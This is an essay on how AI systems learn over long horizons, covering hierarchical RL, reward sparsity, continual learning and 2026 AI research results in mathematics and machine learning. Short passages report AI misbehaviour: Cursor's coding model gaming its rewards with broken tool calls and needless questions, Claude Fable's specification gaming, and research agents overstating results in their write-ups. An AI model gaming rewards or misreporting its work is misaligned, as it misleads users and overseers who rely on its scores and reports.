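In many hierarchical systems, people choose the large actions. *Hierarchical Soft Actor-Critic for Sparse-Reward Long-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Elashaal, Hfaiedh and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated drone that searches for people and objects at sea. Every 30 steps, an upper policy picks one of four goals, such as "explore area" or "track object", and a lower policy controls the flight. The drone succeeded in 50.9 percent of training episodes, compared with 28.7 percent for a version without the upper level. On test images, the rates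 were 40 and 30 percent.

This is weak evidence because the paper compares only one rival method, the researchers chose the four goals, and the paper's totals for the amount of training don't agree with each other. The listed inputs also include the target's position, which removes most of the need to search.

### Large steps inside a sequence model

Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues at Google found a more interesting source of options inside a network that had learned to predict behaviour (*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, 2025). They trained a sequence model to predict the next action in recordings of expert agents that visited coloured places in a particular order. Some of the agents moved on a grid, and others were simulated four-legged robots whose joints had to be controlled individually. The recordings contained no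 rewards and no labels for the agents' goals.

The model nevertheless came to represent the current subgoal in its internal activity, because knowing that an agent is heading for blue makes its next step easier to predict. Kobayashi and colleagues froze the model and trained a second network to steer that activity. This controller applies one steady push, such as "go to blue", until an internal switch triggers a change to another. The push and the switch serve as an option's policy and stopping rule. After training, the switch triggered changes almost exactly when the experts had moved on to a new subgoal, although it had not been given those times.

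The next tasks were harder, with longer sequences of places in new orders and a single reward for completing the whole sequence. When the sequence model chose one small action at a time, it succeeded about once in a million attempts, so GRPO had almost no successes to learn from. RL that chose among the controller's pushes reached a high success rate. Every alternative that Kobayashi and colleagues tried failed to learn within a million episodes.

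In one of those failures, the researchers trained the sequence model and the controller together instead of freezing the model first. The controller usually ended up switching only once, at the very beginning, which left it with the option that never stops. In another failure, the controller had to choose a new push at every step. That version also started with a comparatively high success rate, so it could find rewards, but it still failed to learn from them. Large steps therefore seem to have helped with credit assignment as well as exploration.

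However, the method found subgoals that were already in the experts' behaviour, such as "go to blue" and "go to red", and recombined them in new orders without inventing a new kind of subgoal. The models were small and the worlds simple, and Kobayashi and colleagues advise caution about the size of the advantage. If the method also works in large language models, which are trained on text about people pursuing an enormous variety of subgoals, it would matter a great deal for long projects.

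### A case against blaming the length of the task

In *Spatial but Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, Vastola and Rajan (2026) question the usual view that long tasks are hard because the reward comes so late, using a model simple enough to solve exactly. They distinguish rewards that are sparse in space, which few actions earn, from rewards that are sparse in time, which arrive only after a long sequence of actions.

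In their task, an agent has to end up at a target. It chooses a series of movements in advance, and its final position is their sum. The reward is high only if it finishes close to the target, apart from a small cost for effort along the way. The agent learns by REINFORCE, starting from a guess that lands some distance away. Let $d$ be that distance, measured in widths of the effective target, which is the real target plus the spread that the agent's random exploration adds. When $d$ is large, the time to learn is proportional to

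$$\frac{e^{d^2/2}}{d^2}$$

By this formula, starting four widths away instead of three makes learning about 19 times slower, and starting five away instead of four makes it another 58 times slower. This is because a distant agent almost never hits the target, so it gets almost no signal about which way to move. Learning time also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in which the agent has to be right, but it doesn't grow with the number of time steps.

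Late reward has a milder effect in this model. The agent first learns to reach the target by a crooked path, because the reward depends only on where it finishes, and then straightens the path to save effort. Vastola and Rajan call this second stage a refinement phase, and the agent's error during it shrinks exponentially however many steps there are. The phase can still be long if the penalty for effort is small, since only that penalty pushes the agent to improve its path, but then a crooked path does little harm.

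Extra steps affect the pursuit task and the lock differently because the tasks differ in what earns the reward. In the pursuit task, a move too far to the right at step 7 can cancel out a move too far to the left at step 3, so dividing the journey into more steps adds no new requirement. In the lock, every choice has to be right by itself, so adding a step is like adding a dimension, and each extra choice multiplies the number of tries by four. Both tasks take longer to learn when more separate things have to be right before any reward arrives.

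The same distinction applies to companies. A café that can recover from most of its mistakes resembles the journey, even if it takes ten years to succeed. A drug company is closer to the lock, because it needs a working compound, a successful trial and a regulator's approval before its first sale.

Vastola and Rajan also show how to avoid the exponential slowdown. If the agent explores widely when far from the target and more narrowly as it gets closer, learning time grows with the cube of the distance, so going from three widths to four multiplies it by only about 2.4. The ideal schedule, though, depends on the target's direction and distance, which are most of what the agent has to learn. A more practical version arises by itself when the target moves between episodes and the agent can see clues to where it will be. Some targets are then within reach, and early learning makes the agent's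 aim vary more, which brings more hits. This removes the exponential slowdown, so a more varied task can be easier to learn than a fixed one.

The model leaves out a lot, as the paper acknowledges. The agent can't react to anything during an episode, its policy is linear, and it learns separate parameters for each time step. The most important omission is chance. The equations describe the average of a very large number of episodes, so they leave out the variance that builds up over 100 steps. Vastola and Rajan say that, for this reason, a critic used to reduce variance would make no difference in their setting.

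The paper therefore gives good reason to think that a late reward isn't in itself a problem for a learner with unlimited attempts, but it doesn't show this for a learner with few. Kobayashi and colleagues' controller that chose at every step found rewards and still didn't learn, which suggests that length matters when variance is present. The language-model experiments in which critics helped on long command-line tasks fit both findings, because the critics' advantage disappeared once each update drew on enough attempts, far more than a founder will ever have.

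### How people cope

People who work for years with little reward rely on more than the final outcome. They explore out of curiosity, set themselves subgoals, take advice, and feel good or bad about how things are going. Machines have some version of each.

Curiosity is the easiest to imitate, and one example is the uncertainty bonus given to the agent that learned to park a radio-controlled car. Sukhija and colleagues explain that with no bonus, the agent pursues reward under its current model, and with a very large one, it explores regardless of reward. They prove that, under certain assumptions about the system, the gap per episode between an agent that balances the two and the best possible policy shrinks as training continues. Uncertainty about a car's movements is nearly always worth reducing, but a founder is uncertain about thousands of things, most of which don't matter to her business.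 Her curiosity is useful only if it is selective. Unselective curiosity can fail, as it did in the task where the peg never went into its hole.

Machines can also pursue subgoals, but in most of these experiments the subgoals came from people, directly or through recordings. In *ERA*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model that handles images and text to do household tasks and control a robot arm in simulation. They rewarded it for reaching subgoals, had it summarise its history, and assigned credit to whole turns instead of single tokens. It succeeded at 65.2 percent of the household tasks and 48.3 percent of the arm tasks, beating the much larger GPT-4o by 8.4 and 19.4 percentage points. The researchers could reward subgoals because they knew what progress looked like. Current language models can write a list of subgoals for almost any project, which is an advance on choosing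 among four subgoals. It is harder to check whether reaching a subgoal on the list brings the project closer to success.

Instruction avoids the information limit. If an investor tells a founder which of 1,000 equally likely faults is sinking her pitch, she receives about 10 bits. At a success rate of 0.1 percent, she would need nearly 900 meetings to get as much information from the results alone. Standard RL discards this kind of help. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* notes that a research agent may run for 5 to 30 minutes per task and produce a detailed log of its tool calls, reasoning and errors, which training then reduces to one number. This waste looks fixable, because a language model can already read a criticism and act on it within the same task. The difficulty is getting the model to retain what it learned after the task ends.

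The feelings that keep people going are closest to a critic or to shaped rewards. In Byrnes's account, the brain generates reward from a person's own thoughts, so a founder can feel a small success when a plan starts to make sense. SLOPE similarly rewards an agent for reaching a state that its critic rates more highly. Both can reward the wrong work. People have spent years happily improving products that nobody wanted, and an agent whose critic overrated polished prototypes would do the same. The proof that shaping leaves the best behaviour unchanged wouldn't prevent this, because it doesn't limit how long an agent with a mistaken critic will take to find that behaviour.

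## Whether a model with fixed weights can keep learning

Someone who starts a new job in January is usually much better at it by June. Each day's work has changed her brain a little, so she doesn't have to look up most of what she has learned. A deployed language model's weights normally don't change over those months. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that what you explain to a model in one conversation is not available to it in the next, unless the software around it kept a record.

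*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares a model with fixed weights to a person with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories but can't form new ones. AI agents get by with external records, much as patients use diaries and whiteboards. They reread files at the start of each session, search stored documents, and replace the record of their work with a summary when it gets too long.

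A model's context window is the most text it can take as input. A window of 128,000 tokens holds about 300 pages, and some models can take more than a million tokens. Someone who reads, hears and writes 30,000 words in a working day gets through about 40,000 tokens, so a million tokens would cover 25 working days. A two-year project would produce about 20 million tokens, so notes on it would have to be a twentieth as long to fit in a million-token window.

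Continual learning means that a system keeps improving from experience for as long as it is in use, and that the improvements last. The dispute is over whether notes and a long context are enough for this, or whether the model's weights have to change.

### Byrnes's argument about frozen imitators

In March 2026, Byrnes argued that a model can't learn by imitation how to keep learning after its weights are frozen. In his thought experiment, a program like DQN starts with random weights and gets better at the Atari game Breakout over a million updates. A transformer learns to predict the program's next move throughout this process, much as a language model learns to predict text. Engineers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play.

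Each update changed DQN's weights permanently, and later updates built on earlier ones. The frozen transformer can change only its activations, the temporary numbers it computes while processing its input. To keep improving as DQN would, it would have to run a copy of DQN inside those activations, including the rule that updates DQN's weights.

An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do this, because it could consider every possible program and eventually settle on DQN itself. But training a transformer can only produce computations that a transformer can perform, and Byrnes thinks it can't perform millions of steps of a different learning algorithm. The transformer might match the best play it saw, but he expects that it wouldn't keep improving for another ten million moves. In his view, the only practical way to find out where those learning steps lead is to run them and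 change the weights, and a system that does so is no longer learning by imitation.

Byrnes accepts that in-context learning can imitate a small number of updates, which is consistent with Botvinick's frozen networks adapting to a new task of a familiar kind within a few attempts. Byrnes also thinks a language model can imitate a person before or after a month of studying category theory, since people of both kinds have written plenty of text. He doubts that it can imitate the learning in between, at least in a way that would extend to spending years on a field that doesn't exist yet.

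One commenter offered a counterexample, a network trained on the learning history of an RL agent that then improved faster than the agent had. Byrnes replied that if you watch a friend take twenty tries to find a boss's weak point in a video game, and then win on your second try, you have learned how to beat that boss but not how to learn. The commenter conceded that the graph of the network's performance didn't show it outperforming the best play in its training data. Byrnes suggested a better experiment: end the training data while the agent is still mediocre, and see whether the network keeps improving.

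The post's argument is about imitation. In the comments, Byrnes says he also believes that RL can't teach a model with fixed weights to learn continually, and that a closed group of language models couldn't invent useful concepts and train them into their own weights. He doesn't make a full case for either claim.

### The linear algebra test

Suppose engineers train a language model from scratch on text without linear algebra or anything that depends on it, then put several linear algebra textbooks in its context window. Byrnes asks whether the model could answer tricky questions that the books don't answer directly, and develop the ideas further. He strongly predicts that it couldn't.

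His reason is that the concepts depend on each other. An eigenvector of a matrix $M$ is a nonzero vector $v$ that $M$ only stretches or shrinks, so $Mv = \lambda v$ for some number $\lambda$. To understand this definition, a reader has to know what a matrix is and how to multiply one by a vector. A transformer processes text in a fixed number of layers, each using results from the layers below. If it has to work out matrices before multiplication, and multiplication before eigenvectors, it may run out of layers. For the next token it starts again at the bottom with the same weights. A human student might need months with the same books, but her brain would change as she studied, and she would start to understand sentences that had been gibberish.

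Several commenters disagreed. One pointed out that a model can get around the limit by writing. Information can't travel from a late layer back to an early one within a single pass, but each token the model writes becomes input for the next pass, so the first layer can then use a conclusion that took every layer to reach. With 80 layers and 10,000 tokens of reasoning, a model could perform up to 800,000 layer computations in a row. Each token carries little information, though, at most about 17 bits with a vocabulary of 100,000.

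The same commenter argued that RL could train a model to write explanations suited to its own early layers, to notice when it had misunderstood something, and to look for a better explanation. He said the process might be messy and inefficient, as the human invention of linear algebra was. He also thought automating AI research might take very few new concepts, because statistics, machine learning and related fields already have well-developed ones.

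Byrnes answered that whatever the model writes just makes the textbook longer. Textbooks already explain that you can think of a matrix as a linear transformation. He doesn't believe any text, even the notes Arthur Cayley made while inventing the matrix, could explain eigenvectors in a single pass to a model that had never seen linear algebra. If a student could send her finished notes back to herself before the course, she would still need weeks to understand them.

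He disagrees less with his critics about how much work needs new concepts. In his view, a model that has seen billions of lines of code can finish an eight-hour programming task by recombining what it knows, without learning anything. His argument therefore matters less for ordinary work than it first seems, and more for a founder whose business depends on an idea nobody has written about.

Byrnes's reply about the longer textbook also doesn't fully support his conclusion. A model doesn't have to understand eigenvectors in one pass to use them. If $M$ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and $v$ is (1, 1), the model can write out the multiplication one sum at a time, get (3, 3), and see that this is three times $v$. That takes only arithmetic and the definition of an eigenvector. Byrnes grants that a model could follow rules like this without understanding them, but he doubts it could be fluent enough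 to notice, for example, that a problem about a vibrating bridge is really about eigenvectors.

People also begin by following definitions, and practice makes the steps automatic. A frozen model can add worked examples to its notes, but it has to rebuild its understanding from them every time. Nobody in the exchange showed how well a model can do this. Byrnes has a strong case that a single pass can't replace millions of weight updates, but his claim that no written text could make up the difference is a testable prediction.

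### The nearest experiments

Byrnes said that nobody had tried the linear algebra experiment. The closest published one is in Levine, Duvenaud and Radford's *Introducing talkie* (2026). *Introducing talkie* describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, which should contain nothing about digital computers. The researchers showed a series of these models a few Python functions as examples and asked them to write new ones, with 100 attempts at each problem.

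The models did far worse than identical ones trained on web text. Every correct answer was either a one-line program or a small change to an example. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Results improved slowly but steadily with scale.

This is what Byrnes would expect, but it is a weak test of his claim. Talkie's context window holds only 2,048 tokens, or about five pages, so a textbook would not fit. The model is also small by current standards and was not trained with RL to reason at length. Errors in the scanned text slow learning too. In one comparison, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions gained only 30 percent as much from their training as models trained on human transcriptions, although simple cleaning raised that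 to about 70 percent. Some later text also leaked into the training data, since the model has information about the United Nations, but this could only have made the programming test easier.

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes another model on which researchers could try this, with 7.24 billion parameters and an earlier cutoff. Neither model suits the original version of the test, because mathematicians already had matrices before either cutoff. A convincing test would use a large model trained with RL to reason, with a whole field missing from its training data. Researchers would put the field's textbooks in one copy's context and train another copy's weights on the same books. If only the second copy could answer hard questions about the field, Byrnes would be right about frozen weights. If both failed, the problem would be something other than frozen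 weights.

*CL-bench* (2026) is a broader test of learning from context. It has 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks that need knowledge missing from pretraining, such as unfamiliar systems of rules. GPT-5.1, the best model in the original results, solved 23.7 percent of the tasks. In July, *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) reported that twelve methods for improving on this result gave limited gains over putting the full context in the prompt.

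Newer models may do much better. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar puzzle games with fixed weights, especially when the software kept the model's earlier reasoning. But each game has only a few simple rules, so this success may not carry over to linear algebra, where dozens of concepts build on one another.

### Writing a document into the weights

Engineers don't have to leave the weights frozen. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, describe a way to put a document into a model's weights in less than a second. It uses a LoRA adapter, a small add-on that changes a large table of weights $W$ without retraining it:

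$$W' = W + \alpha BA$$

If $W$ has 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns, it contains 4 million numbers. $B$ can be a 2,000 by 8 table and $A$ an 8 by 2,000 table, so together they contain only 32,000 numbers. The scaling factor $\alpha$ sets how strongly $B$ and $A$ affect the model.

The older way of producing such an adapter is context distillation. One copy of the model answers questions with the document in its context, and training adjusts a second copy until it gives the same answers without the document. This takes a long time for each new document. Charakorn and colleagues instead trained a separate network, a hypernetwork, on a huge number of documents. It processes a document once and outputs $A$ and $B$ directly.

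They tested this on a small model with 2 billion parameters. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, the model with the adapter scored 82.5 percent as high as the same model with the passage in front of it. The results on a set of longer documents show how much time the method saves:

| Method | Score relative to having the document in view | Time per document |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation, with the test question known in advance | 90% | 40 seconds |
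| Doc-to-LoRA | 86% | 0.2 seconds |
| Distillation, with 25 generated questions | 75% | 465 seconds |

In another test, the hypernetwork had to store a four-digit number hidden in irrelevant text. Although it was trained on texts of at most 256 tokens, its accuracy remained almost perfect up to 40,000 tokens, five times the model's context window.

These tests measure whether a model can recall and use what a document says, which is well short of learning a new field. On passages where the questions require operations such as counting or adding, the relative score was only about 66 percent. Charakorn and colleagues also suggest that the adapter may bias the model towards assuming that every later question is about the document. Byrnes called the method a cool idea when a commenter brought it up under his post, but denied that it was continual learning in his sense. Running the linear algebra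 test with an adapter made from the textbooks would be a good way to settle this too.

Follow-up work has applied the idea to much larger models. *Internalizer* (2026) produces adapters for a DeepSeek model with 284 billion parameters. With an adapter, the model predicts the next token of an unseen document correctly 84.9 percent of the time when given the actual preceding text, about 22 percentage points more than without one. *Internalizer* leaves tests on real tasks for future work. *vSFT* (2026) uses generated adapters to let an agent change its weights after a supervisor criticises its work in words, so the effect of the criticism could last beyond the current task.

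A model that keeps learning also has to combine its adapters over time. Doc-to-LoRA handles a long document by splitting it into pieces of up to 8,000 tokens and joining their adapters side by side. Each piece adds 8 columns to $B$ and 8 rows to $A$. After 2 million tokens, or about 50 days of the work described earlier, $B$ would have 2,000 columns and $A$ would have 2,000 rows, making the combined adapter twice as large as the original table. *Latent Merger* (2026) therefore studies how to combine adapters from several documents into one of limited size. The risk is that learning from the latest document damages what the model learned from the others.

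### What forgetting costs

Neural networks often lose old skills when they learn new ones, because they use the same weights for many skills. For example, a model with output $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ might learn to output 2 when both inputs are 1, using weights of 1 and 1. If it is then trained only to output 0 when the inputs are 1 and 0, $w_1$ falls to 0 and $w_2$ stays at 1, so its output for the old case drops from 2 to 1. Training on both cases together would have found weights of 0 and 2, which give the right output for both.

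Mixing in old examples therefore prevents a lot of forgetting, but keeping the old data and training on it again can be too expensive. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) describes prediction models at Bosch, where 25 product configurations entered production over five years and the machines generated too much data to keep and retrain on. Methods designed to limit forgetting cut cost-related indicators by more than 40 percent compared with the alternatives, which included simply training on the new data. These models are small and specialised, but the saving gives some idea of what forgetting costs in practice.

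Some researchers have built networks in which some parts keep updating during use. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes two from Google. Titans has a memory component whose weights change in response to surprising input, and it learns during training what to store and what to let fade. Its successor, Hope, has components that update at different speeds, so the fast ones can take in new information without immediately disturbing the slow ones.

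The Google researchers tested a related design on two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. With ordinary in-context learning, the model lost most of its ability in the first language after it was given the second, so freezing the weights doesn't prevent forgetting either. With three update speeds, the model nearly recovered its original performance. Hope also stayed above 90 percent accuracy at 10 million tokens on a different test, which requires combining facts scattered through a long text. That is roughly a year of work at 40,000 tokens a day.

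The largest versions of Titans and Hope trained from scratch had 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters, so it isn't clear how well the approach works at the scale of leading models. It would also be expensive to run, because companies keep costs down by processing many users' requests together through one shared set of weights, which is harder if each user's copy has learned different things.

### What deployed agents do

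Commercial systems have mostly improved the notes. In May 2026, Anthropic introduced a feature called dreaming for agents on its platform. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), a scheduled process reviews an agent's past sessions and stored memories, looks for patterns, and curates the memories. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026) gives recurring mistakes as an example of such a pattern. An agent that keeps running the wrong tests could get a note about it before its next session, but its weights would not change.

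The quality of such notes depends on how well the model predicts what will be useful later. *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes training this skill directly. A model would write memories after one task and be rewarded for how well it used them on later tasks. Some of the later tasks would be unrelated, to teach it when to ignore a memory, and a length penalty would keep the notes from filling the context window. Byrnes's critics suggested something similar when they said that RL could teach a model to write notes for itself, but the paper reports no experiment testing the proposal.

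Cursor, a company that makes programming software, keeps updating the weights of its coding model, Composer. It collects billions of tokens from people using the model and turns their reactions into rewards. For example, the reward rises when a user keeps an edit and falls when they send an annoyed follow-up message. Cursor trains the model on these rewards, checks that it hasn't become worse, and can release a new version every five hours. Cursor described the method in March 2026, according to Daily Dose of Data Science.

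The measured gains were modest. daily.dev reports that users kept 2.28 percent more of the model's edits and sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The model also learned to game its rewards by making broken tool calls to avoid penalties and asking unnecessary questions to put off edits that might be penalised. A founder's agent that learned from customers' reactions could similarly learn to avoid difficult conversations.

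Cursor's system keeps learning from experience after deployment by updating its weights. But it trains one model on the reactions of all its users, which is good for learning what programmers generally like and much less suited to learning why one company built its billing system in a strange way. The agent still depends mostly on notes and context for that kind of knowledge.

Most tests give a model a fixed set of separate tasks, which makes it hard to tell how much any of these systems learn on the job. Parth Asawa, a PhD student at Berkeley who works on benchmarks for continual learning, complains that people discuss how smart agents are and ignore how much they learn. A more useful test would keep the underlying model the same and compare an agent's performance on its first and hundredth days in a job, then make the same comparison for a new employee.

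## How AI agents perform on open-ended work in 2026

Research is a more practical test of open-ended work than founding a company. Founding a company takes years, so nobody can have tested a 2026 model on it from start to finish, while some research projects take only days or weeks. Researchers, like founders, have to choose an approach, notice when it has failed and decide when the work is good enough. A computer can verify a formal proof, but only someone who knows the field can judge whether an experiment answers an interesting question. In 2026, AI systems solved some of the hardest checkable problems but did badly at most of the research that needed expert judgment.

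### A counterexample few people were looking for

The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs among $n$ points in a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid, each point away from the edge has four neighbours at distance 1. Paul Erdős noticed in 1946 that some longer distances give more pairs. Twelve neighbours lie at distance 5, because 25 is both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4², and 24 lie at distance √325. Shrinking the grid then makes the chosen distance 1. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement gives many more pairs than such grids, so that for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$ the number of pairs stays below $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ once $n$ is large.

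In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified proof, followed by a comment from each of the nine mathematicians. The simplified proof exceeds Erdős's conjectured limit with an $\varepsilon$ of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is tiny but enough to disprove the conjecture. The model produced the mathematics of the original proof in one attempt, with no human help after it received the problem. People then used OpenAI's Codex to improve the explanation.

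Erdős's grid corresponds to a number system called the Gaussian integers, the numbers of the form $a + bi$ with $a$ and $b$ whole. The model moved through a sequence of number systems of higher and higher degree, keeping the size of the region it used fixed. The more obvious step is to pick one other number system and take larger and larger regions of it. Will Sawin, one of the nine, explains that this gives Erdős's bound again whichever system you pick, so a mathematician who tries it sees no partial improvement to suggest that the choice matters.

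Most of the proof's ingredients were already in the literature. Mathematicians had used the same infinite towers of number systems to build codes and pack spheres. Arul Shankar still thinks the proof shows that models can have original, ingenious ideas. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the right group of experts would have found the counterexample in about the time they spent studying the model's, but nobody had a reason to assemble such a group. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample from number systems and failed. He had thought of letting the degree grow but found the idea intimidating, and he suspects that AI has an advantage because it can keep working on difficult approaches for longer.

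Timothy Gowers suggests measuring how hard a proof is to find by starting from the shortest string of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. If the hints take $k$ bits and the expert then needs time $t$, the difficulty is roughly $2^k + t$, because someone without hints could try all $2^k$ strings. The first hint here would be "look for a counterexample", which takes one bit, or somewhat more because hardly anyone expected a counterexample. Gowers guesses that the whole string would be fairly short, and much shorter than the one for Guth and Katz's human proof of a related Erdős conjecture. Trying every string can make up for missing insight when the hints take 10 bits, since there are only 1,024 strings, but 60 bits gives about a billion billion, which is too many to try.

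In spring 2026, Byrnes said that language models had not produced useful new conceptual frames. The unit distance result is compatible with that claim. The model combined known ideas with great skill and persistence, and its main departure was to hold a different quantity fixed.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Gowers also predicted that AI would soon solve problems that mathematicians would struggle to dismiss as easier than expected, and it did so about six months later.

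The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. These zeros control how the prime numbers are distributed. In August 2026, an Anthropic employee asked a research version of the company's model Claude to prove the hypothesis. Claude failed, but it raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6 percent to 67.2 percent. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that each solved a well-known open problem (Häggström, 2026, *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*). One of them proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, the weaker claim that the zeros stay away from the edge of the region where they can occur. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with Claude.

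The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that independent mathematicians ran it through several checkers and confirmed it the next day.

Alpöge contributed substantially to the work. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account of how he and Claude divided it. Alpöge had the pair work on a combination of two ideas from a simplified version of the problem, and he found the matching setting in the full problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

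In his example, Sergei Stepanov had proved a similar hypothesis in a setting where polynomials replace whole numbers. The proof relies on multiplicity, the number of times a polynomial has the same root. You can detect a repeated root by differentiating, since the derivative of $(x-2)^2$ is also zero at 2. But nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number. As a substitute, Alpöge and Claude began to examine chains of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested that for a sum over the numbers up to $X$, the chain should have length $\sqrt X$, which means a thousand lifts for a sum up to a million. Alpöge expected this suggestion alone to astonish other mathematicians.

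Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI couldn't have produced the proof alone, because an exceptional mathematician guided the work for months. He is right that the proof isn't evidence of an agent carrying out a long project unaided, since Alpöge supplied the kind of direction that founders have to supply for themselves. But his objection doesn't apply to the ideas that came from Claude once the direction was set, which are what matter for Byrnes's statement.

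Using a chain of lifts in place of multiplicity looks like a new conceptual frame that a person and a model built together. Its usefulness depends on whether mathematicians can apply it elsewhere, and they have barely begun to read the proof. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and say that a proof has to give people insight to count as one. This dispute is about what mathematics is for, and it doesn't make the theorem any less proved. The October result may be a fairer test of Byrnes's claim, since human experts have already worked through it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) quotes one mathematician who finds the implications "staggering".

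### Long runs with a checker

Claude has also done long mathematical work with almost no guidance. In early August, a team at Anthropic gave it a one-line statement of Fermat's Last Theorem and asked for a full proof in Lean. A group of Claude agents worked for eleven days, writing the intermediate statements, checking each other's and proving them. People sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement but wrote no mathematics. Andrew Wiles had published a proof decades earlier, so the agents didn't have to discover whether the theorem was true or roughly why. They did have to break an enormous job into pieces and keep it on track, which is a large part of any long project.

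Agents also do well at machine learning research when there is a score to improve. In the nanoGPT speedrun, contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed quality in as few steps as possible. The company Prime Intellect started its agents from a tuned method that needed 3,290 steps and told them only that a better one existed. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents beat the human baseline.

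Newer models make deeper changes in contests like this. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* compares models on how fast they can make an image classifier train. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 got most of their gains by shortening the training schedule from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75. Claude Fable introduced new ideas and set a record. It also excelled at specification gaming, which means earning a score in ways the designers didn't intend, so scores on checkable tasks are reliable only if the checker catches this.

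Anthropic has applied the same approach to safety research. In one project, it ran nine Claude agents in parallel on the problem of using a weak model to supervise a stronger one, with each agent starting from a different research direction. The agents' score depended on how well the stronger model performed, and Kirgis and colleagues report that they did better than human experts. But people had already chosen the problem and how to score it, and much of alignment research consists of finding out what to measure.

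### Inventing a training method

Having a score doesn't guarantee success, though. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents had to invent a training method that would match Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). SDPO is a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents had never seen the SDPO paper, and they ran experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

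GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of SDPO's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. If SDPO raised a score from 50 to 70, for example, the agents would have reached 53 and 50.4. Their write-ups overstated these results. Two newer models did better, but they had prior knowledge of SDPO and still didn't fully solve the task, so part of the difficulty must lie in making a known method work.

The comparison is hard on the agents in one respect, because it measures them against SDPO, a method that succeeded out of all the ones researchers tried. Most people who set out to invent a training method would also get far less than SDPO's full gain, and Epoch's percentages don't show how an ordinary researcher would have done with the same budget.

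Beating a standard method is much easier than matching a selected one. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes software that turns a language model's research ideas into code and tests many of them in parallel. An evolutionary search, which keeps the better ideas and varies them, found a method that scored 69.4 percent, compared with 48.0 percent for GRPO, a standard method.

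The mathematical results are also a selection. Daniel Litt, another of the nine mathematicians, notes that the best autonomous AI mathematics has come from going through whole lists of problems and solving some of them. Wood adds that a famous success doesn't show how often a model's supposed proofs were wrong. A few successes in a thousand attempts is acceptable in mathematics, because the checker rejects the failures.

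### Two rejected papers

Kirgis and colleagues used research tasks that had no score. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. They gave each question to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8, along with six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, further credit for experiments, and web access. The agent had to write a paper good enough for the conference, and the original authors reviewed it.

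| | Paper on personas | Paper on TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

Both verdicts were clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering without help, understood the questions, and proposed directions close to the authors' own. But then they tested their hypotheses on small datasets they had made up or picked by hand, got negative results, and presented those as findings.

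The agents sent drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human reviewers made later. Over dozens of rounds, the AI reviewers never recommended acceptance, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Both agents had dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after that, although each finished with more than half of its model credit unspent. They also exceeded the papers' length limits.

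The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers are also a small sample, but Kirgis and colleagues saw nearly all the same failures when they repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. The rejections weren't borderline, so they are less likely to be a result of erratic conference reviewing.

### Everyday office work

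Results on more ordinary work fall between the proofs and the rejected papers. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the models by the standards they apply to people. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65 percent. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two that rank highest on Epoch's general index of ability, and found that none met the standard for an employee.

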